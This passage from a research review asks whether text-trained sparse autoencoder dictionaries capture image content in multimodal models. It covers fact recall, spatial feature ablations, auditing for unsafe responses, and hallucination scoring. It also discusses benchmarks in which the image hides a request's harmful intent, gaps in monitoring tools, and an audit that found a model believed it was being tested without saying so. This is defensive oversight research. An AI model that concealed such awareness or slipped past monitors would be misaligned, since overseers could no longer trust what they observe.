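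Most of the transfer took place in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network, and blocking attention from layer 40 onwards had little effect. A text-trained dictionary applied to the word "describe" in a later layer would therefore receive a vector that also carries a rough list of the objects in the photograph. Something similar can happen in ordinary text, where the vector for "it" may carry information about a dog mentioned earlier. The dictionary therefore plausibly has suitable features, but the experiment didn't use a dictionary.

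### Late arrival and missing facts

The layer at which content reaches the text positions affects what the model can do with it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared how well 14 multimodal models recalled facts about something in a picture and about the same thing named in text. For example, a model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and has to say which country it is in. They counted only questions for which the model had already identified the subject correctly, so failing to recognise the glacier would not count as failing to recall that it is in Argentina.

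Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Some of these drops were only two to four percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 questions, but the four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18 points. LLaVA-MORE answered 23% correctly, against 41% for its original language model. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% both ways.

Venhoff and colleagues propose that recall takes two steps. When a name appears in text, MLPs in the early layers retrieve facts about the named entity at the name's position. With a photograph, the model must first identify what it shows. If the identity becomes usable only in the middle layers, the early MLPs that hold the facts have already run.

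To find the layers at which the pictured object's identity reaches the text positions, they trained linear classifiers on the average vector over the question's word tokens, using pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. In three LLaVA-style models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. The questions were written with the category in mind, so their wording could have revealed it, but the early-layer classifiers for the LLaVA models did poorly with the same kind of questions.

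They also tested the explanation on 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong and its language model got right. Copying early MLP outputs for the written name into the multimodal model recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, against 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose the non-random position by estimating where the copy would push the model most strongly towards the language model's answer, which was always correct. The copied outputs may also have contained the fact itself, so the recovery doesn't prove that late recognition caused the original failure.

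The classifier results matter more for a text-trained dictionary. At layer 5 of LLaVA-1.5, the activations at the question's words contain little information about what the photograph shows, so even a perfect dictionary could recover little there. In Gemma 3, that information is present from the start, so the text-trained Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are a good choice for testing whether such dictionaries can capture it.

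Asking the models to reason in writing before answering often helped. Pixtral-12B's score rose from 36% to 48%, slightly above that of its language model, though LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 19% to 18%. Once a model writes "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name becomes part of its input as ordinary word tokens, which a text-trained dictionary can capture like any other text. But the dictionary is then capturing the model's description of the photograph, which may be incomplete or wrong.

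### Retraining dictionaries at the text positions

The most detailed evidence on features at text positions comes from the dictionaries that Batra and colleagues retrained on image–question pairs, with a method they call MMDiff. The whole sequence goes through the multimodal model each time, but only chosen positions count towards the dictionary's loss. For LLaVA-MORE, Naghashyar and colleagues, an overlapping team, report these fractions of variance unexplained after training:

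| Positions in the loss | Starting point | Average over layers | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text-trained dictionary | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Image | Text-trained dictionary | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| Both | Text-trained dictionary | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Both | Random numbers | 0.050 | 0.198 |

Training on both image and text positions gave nearly the same result as training on image positions alone, probably because about 90% of the training tokens were image tokens. Both kinds of training turned many early-layer features away from their original directions. The features trained on text positions alone barely moved, so they are more likely to have kept their original meanings.

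These figures don't include the original dictionary's error before the extra training, and neither paper gives it as a number. Naghashyar and colleagues say only that training at text positions began with "slightly higher error in the very first layers" and then improved very quickly. Venhoff and colleagues applied unadapted dictionaries to the text positions of image prompts in the frozen Gemma model, but they show the error only as a curve and don't discuss it. They left these positions out of their test of labels because a question that mentions a dog would activate dog features whatever the picture showed.

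Even a very low error at text positions would be weak evidence that a dictionary captures image content there, because most of what the vectors at those positions contain comes from the words. If image content accounted for 0.3% of the variance, a dictionary could miss all of it and still have an error of 0.005.

A better test would ask the model the same question about two different photographs. Any difference between the vectors at a given word of the question must come from the photographs, so researchers could measure how much of that difference the original dictionary reproduces.

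### Which features count as adapted

Batra and colleagues used the text-position dictionaries to look for features that multimodal training had changed. They call a feature adapted if it passes two tests:

- Its direction is among the 25% that moved furthest from the original, measured by cosine similarity.
- Its average squared activation on image inputs is above a small threshold.

About 5% of features passed in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B. To pass, a feature had to be among the quarter that moved furthest, even if none moved far. The shares therefore can't exceed 25%, and they could be well above zero even if multimodal training had changed nothing, so they don't estimate how much of the dictionary it changed.

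In PaliGemma 2, a feature could count as having moved even if its cosine similarity to its original direction was as high as 0.88. When the team repeated the training at eight layers with a different random seed, about 16% of features had a similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. Some of the adapted features may therefore have moved because of training noise. Others may have moved because the new data consisted of short questions about pictures, a much narrower range of text than the original dictionary was trained on. Retraining the dictionary on the same questions with the original language model and no images would separate this effect from the effect of multimodal training.

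A separate comparison over the whole PaliGemma 2 dictionary classed 96.4% of features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated and 0.2% as new. This suggests that most directions in a text-trained dictionary still suit the text positions of a multimodal model, but it doesn't show that they describe the image content there.

### Removing spatial features

Batra and colleagues picked the adapted features that fired more often on questions about position, with words such as "left" or "behind", than on general questions about pictures. They kept only those that still fired when they replaced the question with a neutral request, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged. This left 711 features in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2.

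They then removed one feature at a time while the model answered, using the formula Jiang's team had used to remove objects from image tokens, but applying it at every layer and only at the text positions. They tested the models on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), in which the model judges whether a caption correctly describes the relative position of two objects in a photograph. Removing a single feature lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points for the top ten features in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 for the top ten in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 for the top eight in InternVL3.5-2B. The largest drop was 30.6 points, for a feature in PaliGemma 2 related to "right side of".

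The controls suggest that the removals did not simply damage the model. Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points, and captions about relations such as "has" or "wears" changed by less than 3. Removing ten random features from PaliGemma 2 lowered VSR accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. Limiting the removals to adapted features also mattered, because without that filter they lowered VSR accuracy by about 15 points and accuracy on general questions by about 25.

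The reported effect is probably too large, because the team ranked the features by the drop. The largest drops among many candidates are partly due to chance, and the random features were not selected this way. A fairer control would remove as many random features as there were candidates and report the ten largest drops.

The LLaVA-MORE results need extra caution. Naghashyar and colleagues had published results for six of these features in an earlier paper, and five of the six control values are the same in both papers. But the earlier paper describes the control as removing random features from the same layer, while the later one describes it as testing the same feature on non-spatial captions. Three of the six accuracy drops are also identical, although the earlier paper describes removal at one layer and the later one describes removal at every layer. At least one of these descriptions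 is probably wrong.

### The caption or the picture

A drop in VSR accuracy after removing a feature doesn't show that the feature carried image content. To judge whether a cat is to the right of a laptop, the model needs both the arrangement in the picture and the meaning of "right" in the caption. Removing a feature for either one would lower accuracy on spatial captions without affecting accuracy on other captions.

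Batra and colleagues tested how much the features depended on the picture by keeping the text fixed and changing the image in PaliGemma 2. The spatial features kept about 92% of their average activation with a plain grey image, 93% with another photograph, and 87% with random noise. Most of their activation therefore seems to come from the text. The team takes the losses as confirmation that the features respond to images, and they do, but only a little. The neutral requests don't rule out activation from the text, because a feature passed that filter if it fired even weakly on one of five requests, and some of the five still mentioned layout or positioning.

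There is some evidence that the picture contributes to the spatial features in LLaVA-MORE. Naghashyar and colleagues estimated which attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, carried image information to these features. A small group in the middle layers stood out. One head in layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the picture for several questions about things on top of each other. These heads are at the depth where other LLaVA models move image content to their text positions.

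Features for text in pictures give a clearer result. They lost 37% of their activation when the image was replaced with a grey one, and removing one of them at the text positions lowered accuracy on reading tasks by 10 to 28 points, with little effect on other questions. In reading tasks, the question usually doesn't contain the words the model has to read, so these features are more likely to carry information from the picture.

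Researchers could test the spatial features by mirroring each photograph and keeping the caption the same. Mirroring swaps left and right but changes almost nothing else, so a feature that represents the arrangement of objects in the image should respond differently to the mirrored photograph, while a feature for the word "right" should respond the same way to both.

Another experiment compared PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning. Removing the same ten features had a much larger effect after tuning, which Batra and colleagues see as a sign that the model acquired most of this spatial ability during multimodal training. But the earlier version had already learned from images, and it may have been worse at the test and so had less accuracy to lose.

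All these features come from dictionaries trained on a multimodal model's activations, so the results don't directly show what a text-trained dictionary can do. The original text-trained directions may work almost as well. At a similarity of 0.88, the cutoff for adapted features in PaliGemma 2, the original direction accounts for about 78% of the retrained direction's squared length. Repeating the removals with the original directions would test text-trained features directly, without further training.

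### Details that stay in the image tokens

A dictionary that described every text position perfectly would still miss information that remained only in the image tokens. In many models the image tokens never receive information about the question, so later tokens have to retrieve the relevant information from them, and they don't retrieve everything.

Kaduri and colleagues found that the words of the request held a general summary of the image, while the tokens of the answer took finer details directly from it. A token about a particular object attended strongly to the part of the picture that showed the object. In the photograph of the sleeping dog, information about the dog and the sofa would probably reach the words of a general request. The pattern on a cushion might reach a text position only when the model began to write about the cushion, and the title of a book on a shelf behind the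 sofa might never reach one.

The accuracy tests support the same conclusion. Models need their image tokens for longest when they have to read text, charts or documents. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Find the Fungible* found the latest horizon, layer 27, for locating an object from a description. These tasks depend on small or local details that a general summary would probably leave out.

A summary of the image is often enough to answer common questions. Kaduri and colleagues cut the stored context to a twentieth of its size and kept 96% of the original performance on a benchmark of questions about images. But benchmark questions tend to be about things that people notice, so this result is weak evidence about whether a summary would preserve a detail like the book title.

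None of these experiments measured what happens to details that nobody asks about. Researchers could ask the model about the animal in the photograph, train classifiers to read the book's title or the cushion's pattern from the text positions, and then repeat this with a question about the book. If the classifiers could read the title only after the question about the book, its absence after the first question would show the effect of the question rather than a failure to encode the title. The model could still answer a later question about the book, because the image tokens remain available for the rest of the conversation.

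## What this means for auditing multimodal systems

Suppose a user sends a model a photograph with a request that looks harmless by itself but is dangerous given what the photograph shows, and the model helps. Either the model failed to recognise the danger, or it recognised the danger and helped anyway. These failures need different remedies, so an auditor may look inside the model to find out which one happened. If the auditor uses a text-trained dictionary and no feature for the danger fires, it is usually unsafe to conclude that the model did not recognise the danger.

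### What the inference assumes

The argument is "no feature for X fired, so the model did not represent X". It needs three premises:

1. The dictionary has a feature for X.
2. That feature fires on images of X.
3. The auditor inspected the layers and positions where the model represents X, and the dictionary describes the activations there well.

The evidence supports the first premise for common things with names. The evidence is weaker for rare things, since even on text the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. It is weakest for visual details that people seldom write about. Searching the labels for X helps only partly, because a dictionary can represent X through a combination of features whose labels don't include X.

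The second premise has good evidence for particular features, such as the marine-animal feature that fired on 88 of 100 dolphin photographs. But the studies of text-trained dictionaries didn't measure how many features in a random sample keep working on images, so an auditor can't assume that the premise holds for an untested feature.

The third premise is the least safe. At image positions, text-trained dictionaries leave out much of the activation in the early layers of Gemma 2 and in every layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B. They probably fit text positions much better, but in the early layers of LLaVA-style models, little image content has reached those positions, and some details may never reach them.

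The opposite inference, from a feature firing to what the image contains, is somewhat safer. If a feature that rarely fires does so strongly on a photograph of the thing its label names, the match is unlikely to be chance. The inference can still be wrong, as with the "cloud computing" feature that fired on photographs of the sky.

### A hypothetical audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor has 10,000 photographs that users sent to a model. A handgun appears in 100 of them, and the model recognises it every time. The dictionary's "handguns" feature fires on 90% of text passages about handguns and 2% of other passages. It fires on only 40% of the photographs that show a handgun and 2% of the other photographs.

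| | If the text rates held | With the image rates |
|---|---|---|
| Handgun photographs on which the feature fires | 90 | 40 |
| Handgun photographs it misses | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 |
| Share of firings that are correct | 31% | 17% |
| Share of photographs without a firing that show a handgun | 0.1% | 0.6% |

An auditor who relied on the text rates would expect to miss 10 handguns but actually miss 60. The 0.6% in the last row is low mainly because handguns are rare in the photographs. Only 1% of all the photographs show one, so the probability falls by less than half when the feature doesn't fire.

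The difference matters more when the auditor is investigating a single incident. Suppose the auditor can see the handgun in the photograph and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model recognised it, but the feature did not fire. With the text rates, that probability falls to about 9%, and the auditor might well close the case. With the image rates, it falls only to 38%.

Lowering the feature's threshold would catch more handguns but cause more false alarms. If the lower threshold caught 70 of the 100 but raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, there would be 990 false alarms, and fewer than 7% of the firings would be correct. Even the original 2% rate is hard to achieve for images, because the feature can misfire at any of 256 positions.

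### What the public dictionaries learned from

The image rates might be closer to the text rates if the dictionary's training data had included image tokens, so an auditor should find out whether it did. The comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the data for Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope only as "Proprietary", which doesn't settle the question. The developers' own documents settle it for some suites:

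| Suite | Training data according to its developers | Image tokens included? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Text from SlimPajama | No |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Text like that used to pretrain Gemma 3, plus chats | No |
| Qwen-Scope for Qwen3 | Samples of Qwen3's pretraining data | No, since these models take only text |
| Qwen-Scope for Qwen3.5 | Samples of Qwen3.5's pretraining data | Not stated |

McDougall and colleagues took the chat prompts for Gemma Scope 2 from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated the responses with the Gemma models. They also evaluated the dictionaries on text, computing the reconstruction scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. These scores therefore don't measure how well the dictionaries describe a photograph.

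*Llama Scope* (2024) trained its dictionaries on web pages, code, books and scientific papers in the same proportions as SlimPajama. It excluded the activations of the markers that open and close each document. Multimodal prompts often have similar markers around an image, so an auditor should also be careful about applying the dictionaries to those markers.

It is harder to tell whether the Qwen3.5 dictionaries were trained only on text. *Qwen-Scope* describes the data only as "in-house pretraining data", and Alibaba Cloud's announcement adds that the team sampled half a billion tokens from the corresponding models' pretraining data. Qwen3.5's pretraining data included images, since Qwen's page for the 9-billion-parameter base model lists "Early fusion training on multimodal tokens", but the sample used for the dictionaries may have been text only.

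Even if the sample included images, the dictionaries might not have learned from all of them. The Qwen Team discarded activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. Most of these came from the first token of a sequence in two Qwen3 models, but image tokens can also have very large norms, so the filter could have removed some of them. An auditor can get a more useful answer by measuring the reconstruction error on Qwen3.5's image tokens directly.

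### Checks an auditor can make

One of the simplest checks needs no dictionary. An auditor can remove a handgun from a photograph, leave the rest unchanged and compare the model's answers to the two versions. If the answers consistently differ, the model was responding to the handgun or to something else the edit disturbed. Removing an unrelated object of similar size instead helps distinguish these two explanations. If removing the handgun doesn't change the answer, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have recognised the handgun without mentioning it.

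Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, combined this kind of test with dictionaries for Gemma 3 4B. For each word of a caption, they multiplied how strongly each feature fired by how much its direction raised that word's score, and added up the results for each image patch. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much the word's probability fell. In their examples, removing the patches found with transcoders lowered the probability more than removing those found with sparse autoencoders.

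They also paired photographs with questions that don't depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" For these questions, removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect. An auditor needs a control like this, because a method that always highlights some part of the image can't show on its own that the image affected the answer.

**Auditors can test each feature that matters to the audit on both text and images.** They can run the comparison proposed earlier for the marine-animal feature, using passages and photographs with and without the concept the feature is supposed to detect. The photographs should resemble what the model receives in use, because a feature that works on professional pictures of handguns may fail on blurred security footage. The photographs without the concept should include near misses, such as toy guns and power drills for a handgun feature.

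A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a feature fires. If it fires on 40 of 100 photographs, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 31% to 50%. If it fires on all 100, it could still miss up to about 3% of such photographs. Testing dozens of features would therefore take thousands of labelled photographs, which would be a significant expense but cost much less than training a model.

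**Auditors should report reconstruction error separately for image and text positions.** A combined figure can hide a failure on images. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 text tokens and one photograph with 256 image tokens, and the dictionary fails to reconstruct 20% of the variance at text positions and 80% at image positions. If both kinds of position have the same variance, the overall error is 21.5%, close to the 20% for text alone.

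The auditor should also report the error layer by layer and check whether a few very long vectors dominate it. A high error means that the dictionary doesn't describe a large part of the activation. That part could contain X, but a high error doesn't prove that the dictionary missed it.

The auditor should also check whether the feature fires on the wrong sense of a word in its label, by looking at photographs drawn at random from its strong and weak firings and by testing it on photographs of the other meanings of the words in the label. This may also turn up errors that have nothing to do with the word, like the feature in a joint dictionary that fired on pugs and on the word "umpire".

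**An auditor can compare the text-trained dictionary with a second one.** A joint dictionary, or a text-trained one adapted to multimodal activations, may have features for visual content that the first lacks. Yang and colleagues have released joint transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. If only the second dictionary has a feature that responds to a given visual concept, the first probably has a gap. If neither has one, the evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept is only a little stronger, because both dictionaries could miss it if it is rare.

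A dictionary trained from scratch on multimodal data isn't necessarily better than one adapted from text. Batra and colleagues trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from random starting values, then looked for spatial features by ranking its features by how much more often they fired on spatial questions. The top ten were all in one early layer and fired on every test sample. Removing them changed accuracy on spatial captions by only 0.22 points on average, while removing features found by adapting a text-trained dictionary lowered it by 10.11 points.

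The adapted dictionary needs new labels too. Batra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each feature using the image-text examples on which the feature fired most strongly, then tested how well the label predicted firing on other examples. One feature was labeled "facing direction relations" and had an F1 score of 0.8. An auditor could use such scores to decide which labels to trust.

Training a linear classifier to detect a concept in the activations takes less compute than training a second dictionary. If the classifier reliably detects handguns at a layer where the dictionary's "handguns" feature stays inactive, the activations contain the information but the dictionary does not capture it. However, the model may not use that information.

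An auditor can test whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature's direction and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions. This test covers only the features in the dictionary, so the auditor also needs to know how much of the model's answer depends on what the dictionary left out.

Yang and colleagues' tracing method offers a way to measure this. At each layer, they keep the transcoder's error,

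e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x),

where TC(x) is the transcoder's approximation, and include it in the trace alongside the features. With the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for one prompt, the contributions to the answer's score add up exactly. If features contributed 3 points of a score of 10 and errors contributed 7, the named features would explain less than a third of it. The auditor then shouldn't conclude much from the absence of a "handguns" feature. The trace applies to one prompt and holds attention fixed, so a large change to the photograph might need a new trace.

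After these checks, the auditor can make a narrower, quantified claim, such as "The handguns feature at layer 20 did not fire. It fires on 40% of comparable photographs, and the dictionary misses 35% of the variance at these positions." Readers can then judge how much weight to give the absence of a firing.

### Removing features behind unsafe responses

The best evidence that dictionaries can help with multimodal safety comes from MMDiff, Batra and colleagues' method for adapting text-trained dictionaries to multimodal activations. They tested it on PaliGemma 2 with VLSBench, a benchmark in which only the image reveals a request's harmful intent. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, classified each response by whether it went along with the unsafe action.

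A search for adapted features that fired more on unsafe requests than on ordinary questions about images found 1,061 candidates. In each of six categories of harm, removing the top feature's direction at the text positions lowered the attack success rate. The reductions ranged from 18% to 28% and averaged 24%.

In one control, accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about images changed by less than one percentage point. In the other, removing a feature led to at most one additional unsafe response across 100 harmless requests with harmless images.

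The six features are not typical of the candidates. Across all 1,061, removing one feature cut attack success by 9.67% on average, while the controls still barely changed. This effect is meaningful for a single direction but much smaller than the headline figure. Batra and colleagues also report that removing some candidates made the model produce broken text instead of refusing, and they had to filter these out afterwards.

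The controls would miss some kinds of damage. A model could pass the yes-or-no test and still write incoherent long answers. The harmless requests test whether the model becomes unsafe, so they wouldn't show whether it had started refusing reasonable requests. A random-feature control would also help, but Batra and colleagues report one only for the spatial task.

It is also unclear why the attacks failed. Removing a feature related to self-harm could make the model more cautious, or make it lose track of the topic and give an irrelevant answer. The judge might count either response as a failed attack. In the second case, removal would make the model less able to recognise danger, which an auditor would not want. Reading the responses and sorting them into refusals, irrelevant answers and incoherent text would distinguish these cases.

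The same features might not work well as alarms. The odds that they fired on a token were between 4 and 9 times as high for unsafe requests as for ordinary questions. If a feature fires on 5% of tokens in ordinary questions, odds 8 times as high mean that it fires on about 30% of tokens in unsafe requests. The groups clearly differ, but when unsafe requests are rare, most firings would still come from ordinary questions.

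MMDiff supports using adapted dictionaries to find directions that affect unsafe responses. It doesn't test whether the original text-trained features would work as well, or whether the model has missed the danger when no relevant feature fires.

### Detecting and reducing hallucinations

A multimodal model hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the picture. An auditor could look for this by comparing the features that fire on the answer with those that fire on the image. Liang and colleagues did this with their dictionary that has separate sets of features for images, for text and for both. They defined a grounding score,

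score = (shared features that fire on both the answer and the image) / (shared features that fire on the answer).

If an answer activates 40 shared features and the image activates 30 of those 40, the score is 0.75. In all three models tested on 500 COCO photographs, objects that were in the picture had significantly more support from the image than hallucinated ones.

They then used the score to train the models. For each image, they took two candidate answers, marked the one with the higher score as better, and trained the model to prefer it. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucinated object on Object HalBench, before training and after training with two ways of choosing the better answer:

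| Model | Before training | GPT-4V ratings | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7 | 43.7 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.0 | 30.3 | 21.0 |

Some of the gain in the LLaVA models could come from mentioning fewer objects, but that is not the main explanation. On another benchmark, the share of the image's objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned fell from 51.8% to 48.0% with the grounding score and rose to 54.3% with the GPT-4V ratings. But when the model produced its own candidate answers for training, coverage was about 51% with both methods, and the grounding score still led to far fewer hallucinations (23.0% against 42.3%).

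The type of dictionary seems to matter. A rival method that scored answers with an ordinary joint dictionary raised the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 52.7% to 59.3%. Its scoring rule also differed, so the dictionary may not be the only cause. But when Liang and colleagues removed the separate image and text features from their own design, the results got worse in all three models.

If a text-trained dictionary's "zebras" feature fires on the word but often misses zebras in photographs, correct mentions of zebras would look like hallucinations under this score. The paired tests described above would show which features are unsuitable.

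The score is also mainly a test of objects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on attributes and relations, so it may miss an answer that swaps who is feeding whom. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters. If the score is used for training, a model may eventually learn to score well without describing the picture better, and an auditor would then need a different measure.

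Their work also gives a reason to be careful with judge models. They added cautious phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 answers without changing the claims about the image. Three judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave the reworded answers significantly higher scores. The matching rate and MMDiff's attack success rate also depend on judge models, so an auditor should check some of the judges' verdicts by hand.

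Damianos and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations from the pattern of computation instead of from particular features. Their transcoders for Gemma 3 4B had 40,960 features per layer and were trained on 200 million tokens of text-only data, then 300 million of multimodal data. They took 150 of the model's answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark, of which GPT-5 labeled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They computed five numbers from the trace of each answer, such as how far apart in the sequence the connected features were and how evenly activation was spread over the features.

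The average differences were small. The mean distance was 64.5 tokens for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. A simple classifier using all five numbers had an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for guessing.

That is some signal, but too little to flag hallucinations reliably in practice. Suppose the classifier were right about 60% of hallucinated answers and 60% of correct ones, and 100 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated. It would catch 60 hallucinations and wrongly flag 360 correct answers. The signal might also partly reflect answer length, since longer answers allow greater distances between tokens. Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary.

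### What developers report

Developers have published little about how well their interpretability tools handle images. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 to support safety research, and McDougall and colleagues list problems it might help with, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and audits for hidden goals. They also ask how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice. None of the problems they list is specifically about images, although knowing how much dictionaries miss would be especially useful for images. *Qwen-Scope* leaves monitoring and auditing to future work and doesn't single out image input either.

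Anthropic has gone further in using such tools on its own models, but its recent work relies less on fixed lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The paper's summary of the audit doesn't mention images.

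Such a tool could avoid the first premise of the audit argument, because it can describe a concept with no entry in any dictionary. The other two premises still matter. If it learned only from text activations, it might describe image tokens badly, and its descriptions could be fluent even when wrong. An auditor could test it much as they would test a dictionary, by checking its descriptions against photographs and measuring how well the rebuilt activation matches the original at image positions.

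Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has turned towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Reading their outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, which increases the need for tools that read activations. Anthropic's production monitors already build on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. There is not yet enough evidence to give text-trained dictionaries that role for images either, because in most cases nobody has measured how often their features miss what a photograph shows.
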